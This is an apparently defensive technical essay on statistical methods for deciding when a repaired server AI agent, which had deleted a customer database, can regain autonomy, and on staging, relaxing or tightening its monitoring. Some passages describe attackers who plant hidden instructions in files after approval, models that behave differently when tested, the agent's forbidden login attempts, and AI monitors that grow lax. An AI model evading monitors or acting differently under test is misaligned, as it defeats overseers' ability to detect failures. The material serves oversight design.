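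One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. This ignores the clean demands before the failure, which seems cautious, but it also ignores the failure, and an early failure is evidence of poor software. Littlewood and Wright point out that if a regulator keeps repeating the test, any software will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes a fault. Suppose the server agent has to complete 60,000 clean sessions in a row, and every repair is useless, so it keeps failing once in 20,000 sessions. On average, it would pass after about 382,000 sessions, or 190 days of use, after failing about 19 times.

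Littlewood and Wright's alternative keeps the failure in the count. The software needs 4,602 demands in total if it never fails, 6,635 if it fails once and 8,402 if it fails twice. If it fails on demand 1,000, it needs 5,635 demands without failure after the repair, about 1,000 more than in the original test. If it fails on demand 4,602, the last of the original test, it needs only 2,033 more. Repeating the original test is therefore too lenient if the failure came before demand 2,033, and stricter than this rule requires if it came later.

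They prefer a second, stricter rule, which sets a minimum probability that the next batch of demands will be free of failures. Their reason is that a regulator can't judge from an upper bound on the failure rate how likely the software is to get through its next period of use. In one version of the rule, software with no failures still passes after 4,602 demands, but after one failure it needs 9,229 in total. A failure always makes the next test longer under this rule. Even if the software fails on the last demand of the first test, it has to complete another 4,627.

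Neither rule assumes that the repair made the system more reliable. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. The little evidence they had suggested that individual faults' contributions vary by several orders of magnitude and can be very small.

The rules also ignore the possibility that a repair introduces a worse fault, and Littlewood and Wright admit that this makes the rules less cautious than they should be. The problem is greatest after a late failure. The first rule then requires 2,033 failure-free demands, which by themselves would support a rate of only about one failure in 440 demands. The rest of the evidence comes from the software before the repair.

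### Counting the old failure, or betting on the repair

The table applies both rules to the server agent, assuming 95% confidence, a tolerated rate of one failure in 20,000 sessions and monitoring that catches every failure. Under the prediction rule, the agent needs a 95% chance of completing its next 3,160 or so sessions without a failure, which gives the same starting requirement as the other rule.

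| Failures so far | Total sessions, rate rule | Total sessions, prediction rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 122,000 |
| 2 | 126,000 | 183,000 |

The agent had already handled 20,000 sessions with one failure before its suspension. If that failure still counts, the agent needs 75,000 more clean sessions under the rate rule, which would take about 38 days instead of 30. Under the prediction rule, it needs 102,000, or 51 days. If the agent fails again 30,000 sessions after its return, it then needs another 76,000 clean sessions under the rate rule or 133,000 under the prediction rule.

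The company's trial, which requires 200,000 sessions and tolerates a rate of one in 50,000, treats the repaired agent as new. Counting the old failure would raise the total requirement to about 316,000 sessions, assuming recall was also 75% before the incident. The agent would have 296,000 sessions left, which would take 148 days, just within the trial's 150-day limit.

The company could instead assume that the repair either worked fully or did nothing. If it worked, the agent never has this failure again; if not, it still fails once in 20,000 sessions. Let q be the probability, before the trial, that the repair worked. After n clean sessions, the probability becomes:

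q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × e^(−n/20,000))

Someone who starts at 70% confidence reaches 99% after about 75,000 clean sessions, and someone who starts at 90% reaches it after 48,000. With a recall of 75%, these figures rise to 100,000 and 64,000. The rate rule also gives 75,000, but only by coincidence, since it concerns how often the agent fails, whatever the cause.

This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If the old agent failed only once in 100,000 sessions, the person who starts at 70% needs 375,000 clean sessions. The formula also leaves out repairs that partly work. One that halved the failure rate would have about a 15% chance of producing 75,000 clean sessions, compared with about 2% for a useless one.

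The starting probability needs evidence from before the trial. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists several kinds that assessors use for safety-critical software, including long successful use elsewhere, detailed expert analysis of the code, and the quality of the development process. For the server agent, the best evidence would be a cause that engineers can reproduce, replays in which the old version often fails and the repaired one doesn't, and the company's record with similar repairs. A starting figure of 90% is easier to defend if engineers have removed the agent's credentials for customer databases than if they have added a warning to its instructions, because they can check directly that the credentials are gone.

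Even good evidence of this kind is mostly about the known failure. The head of risk might reasonably be 90% confident that the agent won't repeat the original deletion, but much less confident that its other serious failures will be rare.

A head of risk who has too little evidence for a full set of prior probabilities can use conservative Bayesian inference instead. Salako and Muhammad caution that the worst-case prior depends on the claim being assessed. A prior that is pessimistic about the failure rate may not be the most pessimistic one about the chance of no failures next month, so the assessor has to repeat the calculation for each claim.

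### Which updates restart the count

Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts after any change, including changes an agent makes to itself by learning from experience. They recommend treating every such change the agent keeps as a repair with its own version number.

Restarting the count after every change can make a trial impossible to finish. If the company updates the server agent monthly, each version handles only 60,000 sessions. With a recall of 75%, a month with no detected failures rules out only rates above one in 15,000, and no version reaches 200,000 sessions. The company could freeze the agent for 100 days, but it might need to install an urgent security fix before then.

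Pooling the versions doesn't solve the problem, because the result only applies to their average failure rate. Twelve clean months would give the company 720,000 sessions, enough to rule out an average rate above one in 240,000 if recall were perfect. The latest of the twelve versions could still fail once in 20,000 sessions if the others almost never failed.

Some changes leave much of the earlier evidence usable. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, describe how to find out which logged sessions still count by working out what the changed system would have done in each one:

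1. If it would have acted as before at every step, the logged result still counts.
2. If a new rule would have ended the session, the company uses the log up to that point. It decides beforehand how to value a stopped session, for example as a failed task with no further harm.
3. If the changed system would have acted differently and carried on, the log can't show what would have happened next. The company has to find enough similar cases in the log, rerun the session from a saved state, or assume the worst.

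Suppose the server agent has completed 100,000 clean sessions when engineers add a rule that blocks large deletions without a second approval. The rule would have blocked something in 1,000 of those sessions, so the other 99,000 still count. If the rule ends the session, engineers can judge the remaining 1,000 from the log. If it lets the agent look for another method, the agent might find a more dangerous one, so engineers have to rerun those sessions. Rerunning a random 100 would not be enough, because even if all of them were clean, up to 3% of the blocked sessions could lead to failures, or about one in 3,300 of all sessions.

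Zhao and colleagues tested the method on an agent that worked with system commands in a sandbox. A log of 7,200 sessions was not enough to decide whether to accept either of two rules that let the agent try again. They then reran only the sessions that each rule would have blocked and reached the same decisions as live tests, with half the agent calls that a live test designed for those decisions would have needed. But the predictions had a permitted error of 1.5 percentage points, which is far too large for a target of one failure in 50,000 sessions.

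The log also has to show when harm occurred. If it records only that a session ended in harm, nobody can tell whether a new rule would have stopped the agent in time. In the sandbox experiments, leaving out this detail raised the upper limit on harm that the researchers could certify by as much as 2.5 times.

The method assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent doesn't know about the new rule beforehand. When the researchers told the agent about the rule, their predictions no longer matched its live behaviour. The first assumption fails if a model provider changes a model without changing its name. The company should therefore insist on a version that the provider won't change, and could rerun a standard set of sessions each week to look for unexplained changes.

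The table shows how this reasoning applies to different changes.

| Change to the server agent | Earlier sessions that still count |
|---|---|
| A stricter rule that ends the session | All, if the log shows when any harm occurred |
| A rule that blocks an action and lets the agent continue | Those the rule would not have affected, plus any that engineers rerun |
| New instructions, a new tool or a new model | Those in which a rerun produces the same actions throughout |
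| Permission to do new kinds of work | None, as evidence about the new work |

A new model will often nearly restart the count, because small differences in behavior add up over a session's many steps. If the new model had a 99% chance of choosing the same action as the old one at each step, independently of the other steps, about 61% of 50-action sessions would match from start to finish. At 95% agreement, only 8% would. Engineers need the original random settings to rerun the sessions. The way a provider groups requests for processing can also change a model's output.

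Research on self-driving cars offers another way to carry evidence over. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, as described by Salako and Muhammad, use safe driving before a change to support a claim about safety afterwards, if the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes similar arguments for a system that moves to a new environment, where the assessor needs evidence that it is "no worse" there than before.

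The strength of the evidence that the update did no harm limits what the old record can prove about the new version. Suppose the server company is 95% confident that the old version met its target and 90% confident that the update did no harm. The remaining doubts of 5% and 10% could add up to 15%, so the company can claim only 85% confidence that the new version meets the target. More data on the old version could raise this to 90% at most. To go higher, the company needs better tests of the update or clean sessions with the new version.

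### When the trial is easier than full service

A cautious company often limits a returned agent to simple tasks and experienced users. This is sensible, but it leads to fewer recorded failures than full service would.

Suppose the server agent fails once in every 2,000 sessions that involve customer databases and never in other work. The table shows how the same agent would perform in a month of 60,000 sessions, for different mixes of work.

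| Share of sessions with customer databases | Overall failure rate | Chance of a clean month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 200,000 | 74% |
| 5% | 1 in 40,000 | 22% |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 | 5% |

If the company starts the agent with a 1% share, it will probably see no failures in the first month, but it should expect three a month after moving to 10%.

To avoid this mistake, the company can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate for each kind of work, then weight the bounds by the mix it expects in full service. When sessions with customer databases are 1% of the total, a month without failures includes only 600 of them, which is enough to rule out failure rates above one in 200 for that work. If such sessions make up 10% of full service, the agent could still fail in one session in 2,000 overall, even if its other work were perfect. Applying the rule of three to all 60,000 sessions would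 give a bound of one in 20,000, which is ten times too low.

In their work on self-driving cars, Salako and Muhammad count records separately for each "operational slice", such as dry daytime driving in a city at 10 to 15 metres a second with one software version. A drive that differs only in speed can belong to another slice. Narrower slices make the comparison fairer but contain fewer records, so the company should separate only the conditions likely to affect the agent's failure rate.

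Cautious users can also prevent failures before they show up in the record. A user who knows about the deleted database may give more precise instructions, read the agent's plan and cancel the session if something looks odd. Under the company's conditions, the cancelled session counts as clean if the agent had not yet attempted anything forbidden.

The same difficulty arises when a safety monitor brakes a self-driving car. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They cite work that models the car's path without the intervention, including how other road users might have responded. The server company could rerun each cancelled session with decoy databases and let the agent continue. If the agent tried to delete a database in two of 40 reruns, the company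 would have evidence of failures that less attentive users might not have prevented.

### Sessions that fail together

The rule of three also assumes that one session's result doesn't affect the chance of failure in the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider this assumption reasonable when a system is rarely called on and resets between demands. The server agent, however, starts about 83 sessions an hour, many of them on the same machines. A single wrong entry in the inventory could lead it to delete several databases in one night. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, one bad note could cause a series of failures.

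Suppose the agent still fails in one of every 20,000 sessions on average, but its failures come in groups of ten. A group then starts only once in about 200,000 sessions, so the agent has a 74% chance of completing 60,000 clean sessions instead of 5%. To rule out that average rate with 95% confidence, the company needs about 600,000 clean sessions instead of 60,000.

Salako and Zhao describe such dependence with two quantities: x, the chance that any one test fails, and λ, the chance that a failure is followed by another. The chance of n clean tests in a row is:

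(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ) × x ÷ (1 − x))^(n − 1)

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, the software either passes every test or fails every test, so a million clean tests provide no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

Real failure counts often vary more than they would if failures were independent. Pan and colleagues examined 479 occasions when self-driving cars on test in California left autonomous mode. Adjusted for mileage, the monthly counts varied about as much as independent events would for Cruise and Zoox, about twice as much for Waymo and three times as much for Pony AI. Waymo's rate had seemed to be falling slightly, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

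The server company can make a similar check with near misses. If the agent attempts two forbidden logins a day on average, and the attempts are independent, the variance of the daily counts should also be about two. If the variance is six, the company can roughly correct for this by treating 60,000 sessions as 20,000. But serious failures may cluster more or less than these login attempts do, so the correction is only a guide.

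Doubts about independence can also have a stranger effect, in which further clean tests reduce confidence. Suppose the head of risk begins the trial with these beliefs:

- There is an 80% chance that the agent is good and fails independently once in 200,000 sessions.
- There is a 15% chance that the repair failed and the agent fails independently once in 10,000 sessions.
- There is a 5% chance that the agent fails only when the company moves a data centre, but would then destroy so many databases that its average failure rate is unacceptable. The company has no move planned during the trial.

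The table shows how confident the head of risk should be that the agent is good as clean sessions accumulate.

| Clean sessions | Confidence that the agent is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 20,000 | 91% |
| 40,000 | 93% |
| 200,000 | 85% |
| 600,000 | 44% |

At first, clean sessions are mainly evidence against a failed repair. As they accumulate, they also become evidence against a good agent, because a good agent should fail about three times in 600,000 sessions, while an agent that fails only during a move would produce a clean record however long the trial lasted. After about 277,000 clean sessions, the head of risk should be less confident in the agent than before the trial.

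Salako and Zhao found this effect in a more general analysis that uses the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with the evidence. If an assessor starts with too little confidence, favourable tests eventually reduce it further. In some scenarios, a clean record supports less confidence than one with a few isolated failures, because isolated failures suggest that failures don't come in long runs.

Salako and Zhao also found cases in which assuming independence still gives a cautious answer. In the example, confidence would fall less if the head of risk had good reason to think that the agent might never fail. The company would learn much more from rehearsing a data-centre move with decoy databases than from another 100,000 routine sessions.

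### Attackers who adapt

A count of past sessions supports a prediction only if future sessions resemble them. An attacker can deliberately make them different. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who leaves a system alone until its evaluators approve it, then starts to interfere. If nobody checks the system after approval, the attacker can cause at least this many extra failures on average:

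sessions after approval × (failure rate under attack − ordinary failure rate) × chance of approval

For example, an attacker might make one session in 100 fail by hiding instructions in files that the server agent reads. If the company is almost certain to approve the agent and then stops monitoring it, the attacker could cause nearly 20 failures a day. A longer trial would not reduce this number unless it made approval less likely. The result assumes that the attacker still has access after approval and can tell when the company has approved the agent.

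In Singh's experiments with a simulated banking agent, attacks that began after approval led to security violations in 96 of 192 tasks, versus none in 191 comparable tasks without an attack. Both groups had the same clean history before approval, so the history could not show which agents an attacker would later target.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Kaur notes.

Continued monitoring reduces the risk from attackers because the company can withdraw its approval. In another of Singh's experiments, a monitor tracked violations after approval and permanently stopped the agent when there was enough evidence that they had become too frequent. Although the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score, average violations fell from 12 to 3.81 per series of 24 tasks. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 series without an attack. Part of the reduction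 came from stopping the agent, which completed only about 12 tasks per series on average, but violations per completed task also fell, from about 50% to 31%. Such a monitor acts only after some violations have occurred, so the server company would still need a rule that blocks irreversible actions.

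## Easing the monitoring, or suspending the system again

An agent returned to service can regain its freedom in stages. For each stage, the company sets what the agent may do, how closely people and software monitor it, how many sessions it must complete, and what must be true before it moves on. The company uses the record from one stage to help decide how large the next may be.

### How large the next stage may be

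Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that aviation regulators in effect build confidence in a new aircraft type in stages. A type might make 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million or more flights in its lifetime, so the tests can't support a prediction for its whole life. But regulators only need confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a catastrophic failure, that record supports a prediction for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

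Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much more use a system can have before the chance of a failure exceeds a chosen limit. They call this confidence bootstrapping.

How large the next stage can be depends on what the company believed beforehand. Under a flat prior, a stage has at least a 90% chance of being clean only if it is at most about a ninth of the clean use so far. After 2,000 clean sessions, the server agent's next stage could have only 222. The company would need 44 stages sized this way to reach 200,000 sessions, and the chance that all of them would be clean is about 1%. Small stages limit how much can go wrong before the next decision, but they don't make the agent safer.

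The company needs evidence from outside the record to move faster. Bishop and colleagues start from the assessor's confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a failure, and assume the worst about everything else. The table gives their results for a 90% chance of a clean next stage.

| Starting confidence that the system is free of such faults | Largest next stage, as a multiple of clean use so far |
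|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 |
| 26% | 0.2 |
| 52% | 0.5 |
| 67% | 1 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 86% | 10 |

In one example, a developer working at 80% confidence runs one self-driving test vehicle for a month, then three vehicles for a month, then nine for a month. Together they drive for 13 vehicle-months without an accident, which supports another 39 vehicle-months, or just over four months with all nine vehicles.

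Nobody can credibly claim that an AI agent never fails. Bishop and colleagues' results still hold approximately if a good system would almost certainly get through the next stage without failing. A server agent that fails on average once in 200,000 sessions has a 3% chance of failing at least once in a stage of 6,000 sessions, but an 11% chance in a stage of 24,000. The chance of an ordinary failure alone then exceeds the 10% limit, so the multiples in the table suit only the early stages.

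Caution also helps most in the early stages. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) imagined that 90% of new airliner models have an accident at most once in ten million flights, while the other 10% have one in every 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the bad models. A bad model would have less than a 1% chance of completing 500 flights without an accident, so most of the risk is gone after a fairly short accident-free record.

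### Stages for the server agent

The table divides the server agent's trial of 200,000 sessions into four stages. The trial's conditions require the agent to keep the same permissions throughout, while its workload grows and people check less. Reviewers investigate every flag.

| Stage | Sessions a day | What people check besides flags | Length | Clean sessions by the end | Chance of a clean stage |
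|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Every change to customer data, before it runs | 10 days | 2,000 | 97% |
| 2 | 600 | Every deletion of customer data, before it runs | 10 days | 8,000 | 93% |
| 3 | 2,000 | One in five sessions with customer databases, afterwards | 12 days | 32,000 | 80% |
| 4 | 2,000 | One in 20 sessions with customer databases, afterwards | 84 days, with a review after 48 | 200,000 | 41% |

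The second stage, the third stage, and the part of the fourth stage before its review are each three times as long as the clean record that precedes them. The last column assumes that the head of risk initially puts an 80% probability on the agent failing once in 200,000 sessions and a 20% probability on it failing at the old rate of once in 20,000.

The agent leaves a stage only if reviewers have confirmed no failure, the logs are complete, the monitoring has caught at least 75% of the seeds in a test during that stage, and at least 5% of the sessions involved customer databases. Sessions in which a person approved the agent's actions still count, because the company treats a blocked attempt as a failure.

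If the repair did nothing, the agent has a 20% chance of getting through the first three stages. After three clean stages, the head of risk should therefore lower the estimated chance that the repair did nothing from 20% to about 6%. Most of the remaining risk in the fourth stage comes from ordinary failures that even a good agent has. Shorter stages would not reduce that risk, which the company accepts because staff can restore a deleted database within an hour.

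A growing workload also uses up the margin sooner. With a multiple of three, ten clean days support another 30 days if the workload is constant, but only another ten if it rises steadily from zero throughout. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a pilot of five vehicles lasted two years. Then adding ten vehicles a month cut the period they could predict with 95% confidence to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year kept it above 15 months.

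### Why the first good result misleads

Managers can check the record every day without harm, but they will also want to relax the monitoring as soon as the record looks good. Doing so is harmful because an agent that still misbehaves will have some days with no violations. An agent that still attempts two forbidden logins a day on average will have a day with none about once a week. A manager who planned to relax the checks on the first such day would almost certainly do so within a month.

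*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) measured this effect in a simulation of rare events. The true event rate was twice the acceptable rate, but a rule of stopping when the record first reached the acceptable range led to a false finding of success in 78.6% of runs. A stricter rule, which also required the uncertainty to shrink, gave a false finding in 46.6%.

More careful rules can have the same fault. In *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems*, Tal, McCollin and Bendell propose that software should pass after 2,995 tests without a failure, 4,742 with one or 6,294 with two. Software that fails once in 1,000 tests, the highest rate allowed, has a 5% chance of meeting the requirement at each point. Because it gets three chances, its overall chance of passing is about 9% by exact calculation, and it passed in 11 of 100 simulated runs. Tal and colleagues nevertheless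 present the rule as meeting the 5% limit.

For a tolerated rate of one in 20,000, the equivalent totals for the server agent are 60,000, 95,000 and 126,000 sessions, and its chance of passing wrongly would also be about 9%. Littlewood and Wright's rate rule gives the same totals, but it is about what an assessor with a particular prior should believe after seeing the record. That belief doesn't depend on how often anyone checked the record.

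Newer methods account for repeated checking. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal an unsafe failure of a kind not yet seen. The bound holds at every point in the test simultaneously, so testers can stop whenever it falls low enough.

### Wald's sequential test

An older remedy comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, whose test permits a decision after every session. The company chooses two failure rates to compare, here one in 20,000 and one in 200,000, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. It then keeps a score:

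1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each clean session adds 0.000045, the difference between the two rates.
3. Each failure subtracts 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, because a failure is ten times as likely at the higher rate.
4. If the score reaches 2.94, the natural logarithm of 0.95 ÷ 0.05, the company accepts the lower rate. If it falls to −2.94, the company accepts the higher one.

Without a failure, the agent passes after about 65,000 sessions, and each failure adds about 51,000 to that total.

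| Failures so far | Accept the lower rate at | Accept the higher rate if the latest failure came before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,000 sessions | – |
| 1 | 117,000 | Not possible after one failure |
| 2 | 168,000 | 37,000 sessions |
| 3 | 219,000 | 88,000 |

An agent whose true failure rate is one in 200,000 sessions would need about 80,000 sessions on average, or 40 days. These figures assume that the monitoring catches every failure. If it catches 75% of them, the company needs about 87,000 clean sessions, and each detected failure adds about 68,000.

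The test distinguishes only between the two chosen rates. An agent that fails once in about 51,000 sessions, close to the company's tolerated rate of one in 50,000, has roughly an even chance of either verdict. To rule out the tolerated rate, the company should compare it with one in 500,000, which takes about 164,000 clean sessions, or 218,000 if recall is 75%. That test is slightly longer than the planned trial, but if the company chose it beforehand, the agent could recover from an early failure.

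Wald's test can also be slow when the two rates are close. Tal and colleagues compared their rule with a version of the test capped at 6,300 cases, using rates that differed by only a factor of two. The capped test passed software with the better rate in 8 of 100 runs, while their rule passed it in 47. But the capped test passed software at the limit only once, compared with 11 times for their rule.

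### Noticing when a good agent gets worse

The agent may still deteriorate after Wald's test reaches a decision. The company can watch for this with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which keeps a running total of small excesses that would look unimportant on any one day and resets to zero when the agent performs well.

Near misses are common enough to track with such a chart. Suppose the agent normally makes two forbidden but harmless attempts a day, and the company wants to notice if that rate doubles. Each day, staff add the number of attempts to a running total and subtract three, which is halfway between the normal rate and the doubled one. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero, and if it reaches seven, they investigate.

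| Day | Attempts | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 7: investigate |

No single day here is alarming, since even an unchanged agent makes five or more attempts in a day about once every three weeks. With these settings, the chart raises a false alarm about once every two and a half years and detects a doubled rate after about a week on average. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. False alarms will also be more frequent if the attempts come in clusters, so the company should test the settings on the agent's own past counts.

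A CUSUM chart can't replace the test for approving the agent, because it responds to a change in the average and doesn't test whether the rate is below a limit. For this reason, a CUSUM rule stopped in every run of one simulation in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression*.

### What to ease first

Some checks mainly prevent harm, and others mainly produce evidence. The company should first relax the checks that delay work most and add least to the evidence.

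Checks that block reversible actions are good ones to relax first. If the agent no longer waits for approval before restarting a test server, the company loses only the chance to stop the restart, since the monitors still read the session and the log still records it. The rule against unapproved deletions of customer data should stay, because it causes little inconvenience and prevents the worst outcome.

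The company can next reduce the share of sessions that its more expensive monitors read. The formula for the upper bound implies that evidence then accumulates more slowly, in proportion to the share read. The table shows how long the record would have to stay clean to rule out a rate above one in 50,000, assuming a recall of 75%.

| Share of sessions monitored | Sessions monitored a day | Days needed |
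|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 100 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 20% | 400 | 500 |
| 5% | 100 | 2,000 |

If the monitoring costs $200 a day, halving it saves $100 a day but doubles the time needed to gather the same evidence, for instance after the next major update. It is usually better to cut monitoring more for some kinds of session than for others. The company could monitor all 100 daily sessions with customer databases and a random tenth of the other 1,900, for a total of 290 sessions a day, or about 15%. It would still gather evidence about database deletions in those 100 sessions as quickly as before.

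The company should reduce human review last, because people decide which flags are real. It can drop second opinions on dismissed flags or raise the score at which a session reaches a reviewer, but either change can lower recall, so it has to repeat the seeded tests after each one.

Logs, random audits and seeded tests should continue at full strength, because they become more important as other checks disappear.

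The company should make one change at a time and treat each as a new stage. If it removed blocking checks and halved the monitoring in the same week, nobody could tell which change had caused a later rise in near misses. Without other evidence, the company can use the rule of a ninth to set the length of the first such stage. With a recall of 75%, the trial's 200,000 clean sessions count as 150,000, so there is a 90% chance that the next 16,700 or so sessions, or eight days, will pass without a failure. The head of risk then reviews the results and decides on the next step.

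### When to tighten, and when to suspend again

Pan and colleagues recommend that the response to a detected risk grow with its severity. The mildest response is extra logging, followed by pausing, human confirmation, blocking and, for the most severe risks, isolating the system. The company can write down these steps in advance, as it did with the conditions for return.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
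| The running total of near misses reaches seven | Restore the previous stage's checks and investigate |
| A seeded test catches less than 75% | Restore the previous stage's checks and repeat the test with 200 seeds within a week |
| The repeated test also fails | Withdraw access to customer databases until the monitoring is repaired |
| Monitoring or logging stops for an hour | Start no sessions with customer databases until it works again |
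| One confirmed serious failure during the trial | Suspend the agent |
| After the trial, a failure with the same cause as the original, or two failures within 37,000 sessions | Suspend the agent |

A fall in recall needs a prompt response because it makes the other signals look better. If the monitoring starts missing half of the forbidden logins, the running total will usually stay near zero and the agent will seem to have improved. But a single failed test may be due to chance. With monthly tests of 50 seeds, monitoring with a true recall of 80% would fail roughly twice a year. It would fail both a monthly test and the larger repeat less than 1% of the time.

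The response to a serious failure has to change once the trial ends. Bishop and colleagues' method treats a single accident in early use as a total loss of confidence, which they consider reasonable because a good system should have no accidents that soon. But over long use, even a good system will eventually fail. A server agent that fails once in 200,000 sessions will fail three or four times a year, so a company that suspended it fully each time would seldom have it in service.

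The company could instead stop the agent for a day after each failure, look for the cause, and suspend it fully only if the original failure recurs or two failures occur within 37,000 sessions. The 37,000 figure, about 18 days of use, comes from the table for Wald's test. After one failure, an agent that fails once in 200,000 sessions has a 17% chance of failing again within 37,000 sessions, compared with 84% for one that fails once in 20,000. The rule will therefore sometimes suspend a good agent, and customers must be able to tolerate the failures it allows. If staff could not restore deleted data, the company should keep suspending the agent after every failure.

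If the company suspends the agent again, the agent returns to the first stage, and any repair changes which earlier sessions still count. After a milder alarm, the company should require more than a return to just below the limit before it eases the checks, for the same reason that the bar for resuming should be higher than the bar for pausing. It could, for example, keep the stricter checks until the agent has gone a month without another alarm.

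### How people regain trust

People's trust in a system can return much faster than evidence accumulates to justify it. In the driving experiment in *How Can I Trust You?*, with groups of 20 participants, trust in the automation fell after its first failure. Ten seconds after the second failure ended, trust had already risen significantly, although ten seconds of smooth driving shows almost nothing about how often the automation fails. Trust continued to rise while the system worked.

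How trust recovers also varies between people. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, participants aged 18 to 24 reacted strongly to both success and failure and quickly lost the trust that the robot's apology had restored, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it longer. Optimistic participants tolerated a single error without asking for new evidence, while pessimistic ones gave most weight to seeing the robot correct its mistake. Participants became less willing to hand tasks back to the robot after as few as two errors. The study recommends that errors automatically trigger verification or a request for human confirmation. The server agent's rules for tightening monitoring would do this.

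*Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* is an exception to this pattern. It found that trust in a robot fell after a series of error-free trials and rose after failures, which surprised the researchers. A survey of how much staff trust the agent is therefore a poor guide to whether the company should ease the monitoring.

Quiet periods create the opposite danger, that people become complacent and check less because nothing has gone wrong lately. The testers in Anthropic's study of approval requests stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. The server company can look for complacency by tracking how many seeds its reviewers catch and how long they spend on each flag. If review times halve during a quiet month while the flags stay equally difficult, the reviewers may have eased the monitoring before the head of risk has agreed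 to it.

In *CRIDIT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tried to measure the gap between how much people trusted a chatbot and how much trust the evidence justified, as they used it for hiring, financial and legal tasks. Their prototype estimated users' trust mainly from whether they accepted the chatbot's answers, and estimated the justified level from an observer's notes about the system. When users trusted the chatbot too much, correcting its output narrowed the gap in all six cases, although the prototype's policy was to give explanations instead. The test had only 15 sessions, and the observer's judgements were subjective, but it suggests that staff may learn more from seeing the agent's corrected mistakes than from reading how it works.

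### How AI agents regain trust in each other

If the company uses AI models as monitors, they too may check less as the system's clean record grows. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested this with a survival game in which four agents must assemble a four-part password. Each solves one part and can pay a coin to check another agent's part. The game eliminates any agent that submits a wrong password, but if nobody submits a password, it eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that made it reliable or unreliable.

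Chen compared how often each model checked its teammates with and without memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game. The last column covers the games after the scripted agent failed once, in the first game.

| Model | No memory | Partner always reliable | After one early failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
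| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60–85% within a few games when the partner was always reliable. After an early failure, most of them had still not cut their checks to the same level ten reliable games later. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, checking no more after the early failure than it did with a partner that never failed.

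The timing of failures also affected Sonnet's checks. It aimed 57% of them at the unreliable agent's part after two failures in a row, compared with 24% when the two failures were further apart, even though the second failure was more recent in the spaced case. A monitor that reacted this way might pay too little attention to occasional failures by the server agent over several months.

Constant checking was not the best policy either. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most and scored worst, and 99% of its agents' deaths occurred because nobody submitted a password. The percentages may not carry over to real monitoring, because the game strongly punishes delay and Chen ran each condition only five to ten times, with simple arithmetic puzzles.

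The company can still guard against the effect by starting its AI monitors afresh for each session, with no record of how long the agent has gone without a failure, and by using separate software to select the sessions they read. The share of sessions checked then changes only when the head of risk changes it.
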